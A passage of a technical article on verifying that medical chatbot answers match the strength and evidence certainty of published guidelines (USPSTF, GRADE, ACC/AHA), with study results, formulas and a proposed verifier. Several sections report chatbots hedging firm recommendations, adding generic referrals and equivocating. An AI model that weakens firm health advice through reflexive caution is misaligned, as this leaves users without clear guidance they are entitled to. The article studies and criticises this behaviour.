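| Question alone | 69.9% | 87.8% (GPT-5.5) | 50.8% |
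| Follow-up | 70.2% | 90.7% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 64.7% |
| Few-shot | 69.5% | 86.2% (GPT-5.5) | 98.1% |
| Role-based | 75.9% | 89.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 68.8% |
| Chain-of-thought | 81.5% | 96.0% (GPT-5.5) | 72.3% |

Models had almost the same match rate with the few-shot prompt as with the question alone, but they equivocated nearly twice as often with the few-shot prompt. A two-way match score therefore barely reflects equivocation, so a developer who relied on it could make a chatbot far more evasive without noticing.

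A prompt containing only the question is probably the closest to what a real user would type, so the 50.8% is a better guide to everyday use than the 84.7%. But the 50.8% is much harder to interpret, because answers about grades C and I could account for almost all of that equivocation. The total therefore doesn't show whether the models still hedged on firm recommendations.

### Knowing the grade but not conveying it

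Johnson and Gaissmaier also asked the models to grade each service on the USPSTF's own scale, so the models could not hedge. The best model in 2025, GPT-4.1, gave the correct grade for 85.9% of the recommendations. In 2026, GPT-5.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash both reached 94.4%. Median accuracy across the models rose from 64.1% to 80.6%. The models again had the most difficulty with grade I.

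In the same year, GPT-4.1's advice matched the USPSTF only 59.4% of the time, and GPT-5.5's matched 81.3% of the time. Both models often identified the grade correctly but gave advice that didn't match it. They may have memorised the published grades, but that would be enough for a chatbot that only has to report what the panel decided. The remedy for these models is better wording more than extra medical knowledge.

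The grading task therefore helps developers decide what to fix. If a model gives the wrong grade, the developer should supply the guideline text. If it gives the right grade but weak advice, the developer should change the instructions on wording. *AcuityBench* (2026) uses a similar pair of tasks to study how models judge the urgency of a patient's need for care. Models choose one of four levels of urgency for each case and also respond to the same case in conversation.

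### When a hedge is justified

A verifier that treats every hedge as an understatement would push chatbots towards overstatement. It has to ask why the answer hedges.

If the panel's recommendation is conditional, the answer should discuss preferences. An answer for a 50-year-old whose aspirin recommendation is grade C could say, "Some people would accept the bleeding risk to avoid a heart attack, and others wouldn't," which explains why the panel left the choice to the individual. Similar wording in an answer about syphilis screening in pregnancy would make firm advice sound like a matter of preference.

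If the answer depends on a fact the user hasn't given, the chatbot should ask for it. For example, if someone asks about aspirin without mentioning past bleeding, the chatbot should ask, "Have you ever had a stomach ulcer or serious bleeding?" The verifier can check whether the question is relevant against the population and exceptions in the guideline record. If the chatbot can't wait for a reply, it can state the condition instead. "You should have this vaccine unless you've had a severe allergic reaction to it" keeps the "should" and states the exception.

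The verifier should ignore routine disclaimers, such as "Please consult a doctor before making any health decision", because they don't indicate how strong the recommendation is. The breastfeeding answer is too weak for grade B even without its closing referral, because it makes counselling depend on the user's goals and time. Removing the referral from the syphilis answer doesn't change how firm that answer is.

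A verifier should keep specific conditions in the advice it checks. Flathers and colleagues found that, of 541 answers mentioning a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) for generalised anxiety, 539 included a warning about dependence, a limit on how long to take the drug or a statement that it wasn't a first choice. The models also rated these drugs slightly below zero as initial treatments, on a scale from -3 to +3. The conditions therefore matched the ratings, and a verifier that removed them would mistake a fallback option for a plain recommendation.

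### HealthBench on uncertainty

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians, and one of its themes is responding under uncertainty. Physicians tagged some of the prompts as having no uncertainty, reducible uncertainty or only irreducible uncertainty (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*). Uncertainty is reducible if the user left out information or phrased the question ambiguously, and irreducible if the medicine itself is unclear.

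A chatbot can use this distinction to decide whether to ask a question or explain the doubt. *ClinAlign* (2026) bases instructions on a similar distinction, though it defines irreducible uncertainty as uncertainty that only an in-person examination or test can settle. Under its instructions, a model facing such uncertainty on a serious topic should state its limits, avoid giving a definitive diagnosis or dose, and suggest a low-risk next step.

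Neither version treats the USPSTF's grade C as a separate case. The evidence for a grade C service can be fairly certain, and the user may have supplied every relevant fact, but the right choice still depends on what that person values. A verifier that used HealthBench's tags would need another tag for preferences.

Borgohain and Mariathas also measured how often physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians disagreed in 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% with only irreducible uncertainty and 28.0% with reducible uncertainty. Across the benchmark's seven groups of criteria, they disagreed least about hedging (19.2%) and most about seeking context (30.0%). Physicians therefore seem to find it easier to judge whether a hedge is appropriate than whether the model asked for the right information, so a verifier should be more cautious about reporting a missing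 question than a misplaced hedge.

*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), which trains models with scoring criteria like these, includes an example of good hedging. A user wants a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. An answer loses 10 points if it says the tea works as well as antidepressants. It gains 8 for explaining that the tea may help mood but isn't enough treatment on its own, and 7 for discussing the trials without hiding the uncertainty. A general disclaimer would not earn this credit because it doesn't say what is uncertain.

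*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) makes this ranking explicit on a scale from 1 to 5. False certainty scores 1, a generic "please consult a doctor" scores 2, and naming the source of the uncertainty scores 3. Higher scores require confidence in proportion to the evidence and, where relevant, a next step that would reduce the doubt. A separate scale covers whether the model asks for essential information. The rubric is still untested, and its uncertainty scale has no score for false doubt, so it isn't clear how to rate an answer that invents a reason to hesitate about syphilis screening.

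OpenAI has since produced a successor for clinicians. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), it uses real conversations between clinicians and models, and at least three physicians reviewed each example. Because the conversations are with clinicians, it is less relevant to how much a chatbot should hedge when it advises patients.

### The case for caution

Developers have good reasons to make consumer chatbots cautious. A chatbot can't examine the user, and it may not know about an allergy, a pregnancy or another drug. Johnson and Gaissmaier acknowledge that referring people to a clinician can encourage them to take part in decisions and keeps the model from replacing the clinician. A source without medical authority arguably should sound less definitive than the USPSTF. In the study by Flathers and colleagues, models recommended professional advice in 95% of answers to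 patients and caregivers but only 66% of answers to clinicians.

But a hedge that appears in nearly every answer stops carrying information. Let *h*(firm) be the share of answers about grades A, B and D that hedge, and *h*(open) the share for grades C and I. For a reader who sees a hedge, the odds that the panel left the matter open should rise by a factor of

*h*(open) / *h*(firm).

In Johnson and Gaissmaier's 2025 results, *h*(firm) was at least 96%, so this factor was at most 1.04. A user who read "discuss this with your doctor" therefore learned almost nothing about whether the panel had made a firm recommendation. With the 2026 baseline prompt, the factor was at most about 1.4.

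Too much caution may also harm some users directly. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that it can worsen health anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example by prompting people to keep checking for symptoms or see a doctor unnecessarily. They accept that "better safe than sorry" may suit typical users with legitimate concerns, but suspect that some of this caution mainly protects companies from liability. Their evidence is thin because it covers only 21 questions and three models, and they did not measure how users reacted.

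Cautious wording doesn't guarantee safe advice. *MedPRESS* (2026) tests models in conversations where a patient presses them over several turns to accept an unsafe belief. Many of the unsafe answers warned of risks or recommended professional care but still gave the patient a way to go ahead. A chatbot can therefore be too weak about what a guideline recommends and too permissive about what it warns against, using the same soothing language for both.

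It is better to state the panel's recommendation firmly and be careful about the individual. For example, "The USPSTF recommends a syphilis test for everyone who is pregnant. Ask your midwife whether your first blood tests include it" refers the woman to her midwife in a way that helps her get the test. If a developer still prefers softer wording for consumers, the verifier should still report it as an understatement. The developer can then see which recommendations are affected and decide whether the caution is worth the loss of clarity.

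## Checking stated confidence against the certainty of the evidence

An AI answer can give a recommendation at the right strength and still misdescribe the research behind it. Vitamin K for a patient on warfarin with bleeding in the skull makes a good test, because it is one of the cases where GRADE accepts a strong recommendation on weak evidence. Two invented replies to a doctor each get one thing wrong:

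- "Give vitamin K now. Large trials have proved that it saves lives."
- "You could consider vitamin K. Limited evidence suggests that it helps."

The reply that cites large trials gives its advice with the right strength, but the trials are invented, so it claims far more certainty than the evidence supports. The reply that says "you could consider" describes the evidence fairly but words the advice too weakly for an emergency. Checking only strength or only certainty would miss one of these errors.

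### What "studies show" claims

GRADE has standard wording for certainty as well as for strength. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of systematic reviews, lists the phrases in the middle column of this table. The right-hand column is a proposal for where some common chatbot phrases belong, and no reader study supports it.

| Certainty | GRADE's wording | Chatbot phrases that could fit |
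|---|---|---|
| High | The treatment "reduces" the risk | "Studies show", "it is proven that" |
| Moderate | It "probably reduces" the risk | "Studies show", "good evidence suggests" |
| Low | It "may reduce" the risk | "Limited evidence suggests", "some studies suggest" |
| Very low | Its effects are "very uncertain" | "Nobody really knows whether" |

"Studies show" sounds confident but doesn't indicate how good the studies were, so it can describe evidence of either high or moderate certainty. A verifier can safely object to the phrase when the certainty is low or very low.

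A plain statement such as "This drug prevents strokes" has the same form as GRADE's wording for high certainty, but it doesn't mention research, and many patients won't take it as a claim about the evidence. One workable rule is to flag such a statement when the evidence is of low or very low certainty and accept it when the certainty is moderate or high.

A large number of studies doesn't make the evidence certain. "Dozens of studies have tested this" can be true of low-certainty evidence if the studies were biased or disagreed with one another. "There is no evidence that it works" is ambiguous. It can mean that nobody has tested the treatment or that good trials found no effect, and panels could rate the evidence very low in the first case and high in the second. An LLM judge should look for the intended meaning in the rest of the answer and return "unclear" if it isn't there.

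### Reading a grade from inside a model

The verifier also needs to know how certain the evidence is. Developers might hope that a language model can supply this, since it was trained on so much medical text. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, on 20,611 short clinical claims. Each claim was labelled by the certainty of its evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. The models ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and included medical and reasoning models.

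In one part of the experiment, each model had to rate the strength of the evidence behind a claim using one of the four grades. The other part used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the grade from the numbers the model computes internally.

As a language model processes a sentence, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, which every layer of the model updates. Researchers call the list at a given layer a hidden state. The probe takes the hidden state **h** of the claim's last token and computes a score for each grade *k*:

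*z*ₖ = **w**ₖ · **h** + *b*ₖ

It then chooses the grade with the highest score. Training on 14,425 labelled claims sets the weights **w**ₖ and the constants *b*ₖ but does not change the language model.

The probes had a median AUROC of 71.8 on 3,093 claims not used to train them. This is the chance, in per cent, that a probe's score for a given grade is higher for a claim with that grade than for one without it, averaged over the four grades. Guessing would score 50. The probes predicted the labelled grade for about 47% of claims, while the models' stated grades were right for only 22%. Picking one of the four grades at random would be right 25% of the time.

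Adding eight worked examples to the prompt did not help the models. Six models gave no usable grades without examples, so the 22% figure covers only the other 16. Their stated grades were almost uncorrelated with the labels (-0.03, compared with 0.34 for the probes).

Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models contain a signal of evidence strength that their answers don't express, but the accuracy figures exaggerate the contrast. The label was "low" for 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims, so a program that always answered "low" would be right 48.5% of the time, slightly more often than the median probe. Only three of the 22 probes scored above 49%. The probes were also trained on thousands of labelled examples from this collection, whereas the models were given eight or none. The AUROC is better evidence of a real signal, because always giving the same answer would score only 50.

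### A signal made mostly of words

The signal could come from the wording of the claims rather than from medical knowledge in the models. To test this, Tayebi Arasteh trained a classifier that only counts words and short strings of letters, giving rarer ones more weight. It reached an AUROC of 78.9, higher than the probe reached on any of the 22 models. Adding the hidden states to the word counts lowered the score by 5.6 points on average and did not raise it for any model. The best probe used the smallest model, which would be odd if the probes were measuring medical knowledge.

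The probes also failed to transfer between grading frameworks. A probe trained on labels from two of the three frameworks scored 52.0 on the third, about the same as guessing. On new medical topics, AUROCs ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. Tayebi Arasteh attributes the high values to topics whose claims all came from one source, where a probe could succeed by recognising the source.

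Averaging across the four grades increases the effect of this kind of shortcut on the overall score. "High" counts for a quarter of the AUROC, although only 77 test claims had that label. Most of the high claims in the collection come from two small sources with distinctive phrasing. If the probe recognised the high claims perfectly, an overall score of 71.8 would mean that the other three grades averaged only 62. That would be consistent with the median of 59.9 that Tayebi Arasteh found within a single source.

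The study proposes using a probe, or a text classifier that needs equally little compute, to flag claims with weak evidence for a clinician to review. The flag had a median AUROC of 69.2 and was right 70.6% of the time. But 73% of the test claims had low or very low labels, so flagging every claim would have been right more often. A detector that relies mainly on wording is also likely to miss some claims whose wording doesn't fit the evidence, which are the ones the verifier is meant to find.

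### What the labels measured

The labels are a poor substitute for GRADE ratings. Tayebi Arasteh converted grades from four sources to one scale and didn't have anyone check the claims by hand.

| Source | Graded claims | How the source became a label |
|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, an automated database of randomised trials | 19,870 | Top quarter of trials by estimated freedom from bias: moderate; middle half: low; bottom quarter: very low |
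| Medical practices that a later trial overturned | 395 | High, for the apparent evidence before the reversal |
| Community Preventive Services Task Force, which assesses US public health programmes | 224 | Strong evidence: high; sufficient: moderate; insufficient: low |
| USPSTF | 122 | A: high; B: moderate; C: low; D and I: very low |

Trialstreamer supplies 96% of the labels. Its software-generated score covers only risk of bias, one of the five concerns that can lower a GRADE rating. The score also describes a single trial, whereas GRADE rates all the evidence on an outcome. Because the labels depend on rank, a quarter of the trials had to be labelled "very low" even if every trial in the database was sound, and none could be labelled "high".

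The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) letter grades cause a different error because they combine certainty with the size of the benefit. The task force's *Estimating Certainty and Magnitude of Net Benefit* includes a grid in which high certainty can lead to an A, B, C or D. A grade C means at least moderate certainty that the net benefit is small, as the Association of Health Care Journalists explains, but here it was recorded as "low" certainty. On the grade C item about statins for adults aged 40 to 75 with risk factors, a model that answered "moderate" could have described the USPSTF's certainty correctly and still been marked wrong.

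The conversion turned "insufficient evidence" into "low" when the judgement came from the Community Preventive Services Task Force, but into "very low" when it came from the USPSTF. Some of the failure to transfer between frameworks may therefore come from the conversion rather than the models.

One claim from the overturned practices is that lockable pesticide boxes did not reduce self-poisoning in a trial of more than 53,000 Sri Lankan households. Its label is "high", but that label refers to the earlier belief that the boxes did reduce it. Many of the USPSTF items are too short to assert anything. For example, "Screening for syphilis infection during pregnancy" only names a service. A model has to grade the evidence without being told whether the claim is that screening works, saves lives or does more good than harm.

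Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that the conversion involved judgement and that other prompts might produce better grades. The study also left out closed commercial models, so it can't show that today's strongest models are unable to grade evidence. It does show that the signal a probe reads inside a model may mostly reflect vocabulary, so developers should compare a probe with a word counter before relying on it.

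### Familiar grades and unfamiliar evidence

Models do much better when the grade is published and well known. The strongest ones reproduced 94.4% of USPSTF grades in Johnson and Gaissmaier's test. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* covers both cases, because it includes American Heart Association recommendations as well as questions from thousands of systematic reviews.

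GPT-4o-mini judged whether evidence supported each heart recommendation, and it agreed with the answer key 94.0% of the time (the abstract gives 90%). Of the roughly 155 errors, 115 concerned Class 2b recommendations. By level of evidence, 81 errors involved limited data (C-LD), 20 involved expert opinion (C-EO), and only three involved Level A.

These are error counts, not rates, so common categories would have more errors anyway. That probably doesn't explain the cluster in Class 2b, because weak recommendations made up only 16% of the ACC/AHA recommendations that Yao and colleagues counted. The question itself may explain more, because when a panel writes "may be reasonable" based on limited data, both "yes" and "unknown" are defensible answers to whether evidence supports the advice, but only one was marked correct. Either way, the model was least reliable on the cautious recommendations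 that a chatbot can most easily overstate.

GPT-4o-mini also rated the quality of the evidence from 1 to 5. Its ratings averaged about 4.1 to 4.2 for Level A and 3.6 to 3.8 for the two C levels. The averages are in the right order, but a gap of about half a point is too small to identify the evidence level of any one recommendation. The panel's wording may also have influenced the ratings. The paper's sample recommendation, for example, ends in "is reasonable", the standard phrase for Class 2a.

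The models had fewer clues in the test based on systematic reviews, because they saw only a question. GPT-4o wrote one question from each of 8,533 abstracts from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical research. For example, one question was whether chemoradiotherapy improves five-year survival in cervical cancer compared with radiotherapy alone. The models had to answer the question and rate the evidence as high, moderate, low, very low or missing. GPT-4o-mini's rating matched the answer key in 32.1% of cases and GPT-5's in 38.8%. Choosing at random among the five ratings would match in 20%.

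GPT-5 answered the questions themselves correctly for 59.1% of the least-cited reviews and 79.1% of the most-cited ones. Accuracy did not rise steadily with a review's age, so the gap doesn't seem to be due to older reviews having had more time to collect citations. The gap suggests that the models were reproducing findings that appeared often in their training data. However, a review with a clear result may be both easier to answer questions about and more likely to be cited, so citations are an imperfect measure of familiarity.

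The models were least accurate on questions with no firm answer. When the correct answer was "no evidence", GPT-5 gave it only 37% of the time. A model that confidently answers yes or no when evidence is missing would be unreliable at checking whether a chatbot had done the same.

GPT-4o labelled the reviews, and a manual check of 100 question-and-answer pairs found 86 fully consistent with their source. Some mismatches will therefore come from errors in these labels, but probably too few to explain why the ratings disagreed with the labels more than 60% of the time.

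### Recall and assessment

A model can produce a correct grade by recalling the one a panel published or by assessing the studies itself. It can recall that the USPSTF gives syphilis screening in pregnancy an A because websites, textbooks and news stories repeat the topic and the letter together. An ordinary sentence from a little-known trial has no such widely repeated grade.

Assessing the certainty of evidence requires information that the sentence being checked doesn't contain, because GRADE's five concerns are all about the studies. In *Effects of Photobiomodulation on Metabolic, Inflammatory, and Neurological Outcomes*, a review of light therapy for type 2 diabetes, two reviewers judged the five concerns independently, and a third joined when they disagreed. For example, they lowered the rating for imprecision when the 95% confidence interval included the possibility of no effect or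 the trials had too few participants.

Suppose three small trials test a new drug to prevent strokes. Their combined result ranges from 40% fewer strokes to 10% more, and many patients dropped out. A panel starts at "high" and takes off one level for the wide range (imprecision) and one for the dropouts (risk of bias), which leaves low certainty. Some years later, several large, careful trials consistently show that the drug works, and the panel raises the rating to high. The correct grade for "This drug prevents strokes" has changed, and even a medical expert couldn't grade it correctly both times without knowing which trials existed.

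This sets a limit on any grader that sees only the text of a claim. If *x* is the text and *g* a possible grade, then

best possible accuracy = average over claims of max *P*(*g* | *x*),

where the maximum is the probability of the likeliest grade given that text. If a sentence belongs to low-certainty evidence half the time and high-certainty evidence the other half, nobody can do better than 50% on it from the words alone. A model gets past this limit only by remembering something about the studies or by reading them.

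### Automated GRADE ratings

Some software reads the studies, or at least data taken from them. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes URSE, an algorithm that applies an adapted version of GRADE to systematic reviews of randomised trials. On 115 Cochrane reviews, its overall rating matched the human one 63.2% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.44). URSE was most accurate on concerns that it could reduce to a number. It scored 97% for imprecision, which it measured by the number of participants, and 90% for heterogeneity (how much trial results vary), but only 73% for risk of bias.

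*Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of automated methods for updating guidelines, reports a different pattern for EvidenceGRADEr, a trained classifier. Its F1 score was 0.74 overall, but ranged from 0.78 for risk of bias to only 0.31 for inconsistency. The review also reports a kappa of 0.69 between expert judgement and a Bayesian network, a model that combines the separate concerns as linked probabilities. The tools can't be ranked by these figures because they used different data and measures.

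None of those three systems is a general chatbot. The published agreement figures for chatbots mostly seem to cover risk of bias, which is only one part of a GRADE rating. In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (2026), ChatGPT-o3 had a median kappa of 0.33 with a panel of human reviewers and 0.14 with the people who wrote the original reviews. The kappa between those two human groups was only 0.28. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (2025) found that an older model agreed with human reviewers more often than chance, but clearly less often than the best pairs of humans, who agree about 80% of the time.

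All of these scores are harder to interpret because human raters disagree with each other. If two careful groups rate a trial differently, a program that matches one group perfectly will seem unreliable when compared with the other. A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that the program is worse than a person, but it does make a newly generated rating a weak basis for concluding that a chatbot has misreported the evidence.

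People who develop GRADE are automating it cautiously. In *AI-enabled GRADE*, Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026) describe GRADErater, the GRADE Working Group's official tool, which applies explicit decision rules under human oversight. Its developers are still evaluating the first version and plan to add generative AI functions later. According to a commentary from the EBHC Conference on evidence-based health care, language models can help with technical tasks but can't yet replace the deliberation that GRADE requires.

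Better tools would help panels more than they would help a verifier. The verifier's job is to compare the answer with what the panel published, as with the old advice on hormone replacement therapy. If a future model found a newer trial and correctly rated the evidence on a drug as moderate, the verifier would still use the panel's published rating of low.

### Looking up the certainty

The verifier should therefore take the certainty from the guideline record and use a language model only to interpret the answer. The model identifies the claim about evidence, the outcome it concerns and the range of certainty its wording could express. An ordinary program can then compare that range with the recorded rating, as it does for strength. If "limited evidence suggests" can express only low certainty and the recorded rating is high, the answer understates the certainty.

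The verifier should check a claim about strokes against the panel's certainty rating for the evidence on strokes. If there is no such rating, the verifier can use the overall rating but should mention that it did.

Rating systems other than GRADE need their own rules. An ACC/AHA level mostly describes the type of research, so the verifier should compare it with the answer's description of the research. "Several large trials have tested this" fits Level A, and "this rests on expert opinion" fits Level C-EO. Translating the levels into GRADE's four words first would repeat the mistake in Tayebi Arasteh's labels.

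Of the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's letter grades, only A always means high certainty. For B, C and D, whoever builds the record has to look up the level of certainty in the full recommendation statement. That level applies to the *net* benefit, after harms, so it can't be used to check whether a claim about a single effect, such as "Trials clearly show that aspirin prevents heart attacks", is true.

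If the guideline gives no rating for the claim, the verifier can look for a systematic review that rated the same outcome, and name the review in its verdict so that nobody mistakes the rating for the panel's. Supplying the right document can make a model much more accurate. With the correct Cochrane abstract in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini answered 91.6% of the review questions correctly, up from 60.3%, while a random abstract left it at 58.1%. Those figures don't cover evidence ratings, so developers would still have to test whether a model copies a rating accurately.

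If nobody has published a rating, the verifier should report that it can't check the certainty. If it used a model's own estimate instead, the user would have no way to tell that estimate from a panel's judgement.

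## Combining the checks and measuring the verifier's errors

The order of the checks matters, because comparing strength is pointless if the verifier has found the wrong recommendation or has the wrong patient in mind. No published system seems to run all of them, so this procedure is a synthesis:

1. Find every current recommendation that bears on the user's question and load its record. If the answer never mentions one of them, report an omission.
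2. Confirm that the answer and the recommendation concern the same patients and the same action. If the answer covers more people, report that as a separate error and continue with the patients they share.
3. Compare direction (for, against or no recommendation). If the directions differ, report a conflict and skip the comparison of strength.
4. Compare the strength of the whole answer with the panel's grade, and note any single sentence that is much firmer.
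5. Compare certainty, if the answer makes a claim about the evidence.
6. Return a separate verdict for each comparison, or "cannot tell" with the reason.

Step 1 is also prone to error. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose guideline sections by reading summaries of about 250 characters. Its choices included the section the question was based on 91.9% of the time. The top five results included that section 72.5% of the time with a keyword search and 79.7% with embedding similarity. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still missed the section for about one question in 12, though in some of those cases it may have found an equally useful passage elsewhere.

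Existing systems cover parts of the procedure. *SentryLine* (2026), a question-answering system for cancer care, checks each claim against the retrieved passages and ignores the answer's citations, so an invented citation can't help a claim pass. It also checks that the answer gives priority to the latest guideline, and it discards any "outdated" flag that lacks a word-for-word excerpt from the newer text. It doesn't check strength. *GUIDE* rates whether a generated recommendation is consistent with the original, and gives direction, population and intervention as examples of what must match. Its "inconsistent" category includes advice that contradicts the guideline and advice that has no counterpart in it. A verifier should report these separately.

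### When to return "cannot tell"

Guidelines often lack the information needed for steps 4 and 5. *Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations* examined 7,582 recommendations that 23 US medical societies issued between 2019 and 2023. A quarter had no strength rating, and 36% had no evidence rating. When the strength rating is missing, the verifier can sometimes use the guideline's key to its verbs, but otherwise it has no grade to compare with the answer's wording. It also can't judge the wording if the user left out a fact that determines which recommendation applies, or if the wording could fit any grade.

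Developers shouldn't rely on an LLM judge to decide when to return "cannot tell". In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the judges could reply that they were unable to assess an item, but none of the LLM judges ever did. A program can apply most of the rules for this decision, for example by returning "cannot tell" whenever the strength field is empty.

For doubts about wording, a probability is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict. One model in the same study estimated how likely it was that an answer met a criterion, and its error rate fell as the estimate moved away from 50%. A verifier could therefore abstain when the estimate is near 50%, or look for more information before deciding. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026) describes a system for checking diagnoses that consults additional guidelines when its uncertainty passes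 a threshold.

### Scoring the gap in strength

Once the directions match, the verifier can place the guideline and the answer on the source's own scale and measure the distance between them. Each side gets a band of levels, because readers disagree about how strong a phrase sounds. Let the guideline's band run from *g*₁ to *g*₂ and the answer's from *a*₁ to *a*₂. Then:

- gap = *a*₁ − *g*₂ if *a*₁ > *g*₂ (overstatement)
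- gap = *a*₂ − *g*₁ if *a*₂ < *g*₁ (understatement)
- gap = 0 if the bands overlap

A printed grade is a single level, so *g*₁ and *g*₂ are usually equal. The table applies the rule to invented answers, using the ACC/AHA scale with Class 2b counted as 1, Class 2a as 2 and Class 1 as 3.

| Panel's grade | Answer | Answer's band | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2b (1) | "You should take this drug." | 3 | +2 |
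| Class 2a (2) | "You should take this drug." | 3 | +1 |
| Class 2b (1) | "You could consider this drug." | 1 to 2 | 0 |
| Class 1 (3) | "You could consider this drug." | 1 to 2 | −1 |
| Class 1 (3) | "This drug is a good choice." | 1 to 3 | 0 |

The gap is the smallest error that fits the wording, so a zero doesn't prove that the answer is right. "This drug is a good choice" scores zero only because it is vague enough to fit every class, and the verifier should report "cannot tell" for it. The band for "you could consider" is so wide that the rule also misses an answer that weakens a Class 2a recommendation to Class 2b. If the answer names the class, its band shrinks to one level and the rule catches the error.

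For advice against an action, the levels measure how firmly the text advises against it. "You should not take this drug" is an overstatement when a GRADE panel only suggested avoiding it. The same rule works for certainty, with GRADE's four levels in place of the classes. Gaps on different scales aren't comparable, because one step is larger on a two-level scale than on a four-level scale.

Researchers have modelled hedges in more detail than a band allows. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) suggests representing each hedge as a distribution of the confidence that readers perceive. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) does this for a list of hedges, but a group of language models supplied the judgements, so the distributions may not match the confidence that patients perceive.

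The verifier should treat "insufficient evidence" as a separate category from the scale. If a developer codes it as 0, between "suggest" (+1) and "suggest against" (−1), errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, if a chatbot gives a weak recommendation for half of the USPSTF's grade I topics and weak advice against the other half, its average error is zero even though every answer is wrong. The verifier should report "recommendation invented" when the answer gives a recommendation but the panel made none, and "recommendation denied" when the answer is "insufficient evidence" but the panel made a recommendation.

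When direction and strength share one scale, a reversed recommendation can be mistaken for a weaker one. In *Assessing Guideline Knowledge Alignment of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, Lu, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 Instant and DeepSeek-V4 on 38 recommendations about a type of laser eye surgery, with grades from −2 to +2. Agreement with the guideline, measured by the intraclass correlation (where 1 is perfect), was 0.884 for GPT-5.5 Instant and 0.739 for DeepSeek-V4. Lu and colleagues report that every mismatch was "conservative", meaning a weaker endorsement, but in one of their examples DeepSeek-V4 gave −1 where the guideline's grade was +1, which reverses the recommendation. On this scale, that error is the same size as a drop from +2 to 0. Checking direction first would have separated this reversal from errors that only weaken a recommendation.

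### Why the two errors have different costs

The harm a gap could do depends on its direction and the action involved, as well as its size. For a syphilis test in pregnancy, understatement is far more dangerous than overstatement. Overstatement is the more dangerous error for aspirin in a healthy 55-year-old, because of the risk of bleeding. A developer therefore needs two penalties for each action, one for overstatement and one for understatement.

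These costs can set the point at which the verifier raises an alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the answer contains a particular error, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Raising the alarm is worthwhile when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing the error is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the verifier should flag the answer when the probability of the error is above 5%. If the two are equally bad, it should flag the answer only when the probability is above 50%. (Both ratios are invented.) The rule depends on accurate probabilities, so developers have to check that about 5% of the answers given a probability of 5% really contain the error.

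Clinicians could set *M* by rating the harm that would follow if a patient acted on the answer as worded. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, use a suitable kind of scale, which grades a patient's care plan as acceptable or as a minor, moderate or major deviation from the guidance, according to clinical severity. They adjusted the LLM judge that applies the scale against physicians' ratings on 200 scenarios. The scale judges the plan's content, not how firmly the plan is worded, so it would need new examples for this purpose. The verifier should still report the gap in wording and the harm separately, since people can agree that "may" became "should" and disagree about how much it matters.

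### How many alarms would be right

A verifier can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms, because most claims aren't overstated. Suppose 4% of claims are overstated, close to the rate Zhang and colleagues measured with their main judge. Suppose also that the verifier has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of overstated claims) and a specificity of 95% (it passes 95% of the others).

Out of 1,000 claims, 40 are inflated, and the verifier flags 36 of them. It also flags 48 (5%) of the other 960. Of the 84 flagged claims, 36 (43%) are inflated. If the chatbot automatically softened every flagged claim, it would correct 36 overstatements and could create up to 48 understatements.

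In general, if π is the share of claims that are inflated,

share of alarms that are right = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)].

The inflated share may be much higher than 4% in some settings. Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, wrote a short case for each of 59 recommendations in four European guidelines on colorectal endoscopy. They asked GPT-5 (version 5.2) what current guidelines would advise, and three experts judged whether its wording suited the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. The content matched the guideline in 54 of the 59 answers, but the wording was suitable in only 44. It was suitable for 38 of the 44 strong recommendations and just 5 of the 15 weak ones. (Those two figures add up to 43, one fewer than the reported total.)

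The study covers one model and gives a single score for strength and certainty together, so it can't show which of them GPT-5 got wrong in a particular answer. It also judged whole answers, while Zhang and colleagues judged single sentences from models that had the guideline text in front of them. Treating all the unsuitable wording as overstatement gives a rough idea of how much the rate matters:

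| Share inflated | Specificity | Alarms per 1,000 | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 95% | 84 | 36 | 43% |
| 4% | 99% | 46 | 36 | 79% |
| 25% (all of Maida and colleagues' items) | 95% | 263 | 225 | 86% |
| 67% (their weak recommendations) | 95% | 617 | 600 | 97% |

Sensitivity is 90% in every row. When inflation is rare, cutting false alarms helps more than catching the last few errors. Even if the verifier in the top row caught all 40 inflated claims, only 45% of its alarms would be right. A developer should also estimate the rate for each grade, because an alarm about a weak recommendation is more likely to be right than one about a strong recommendation.

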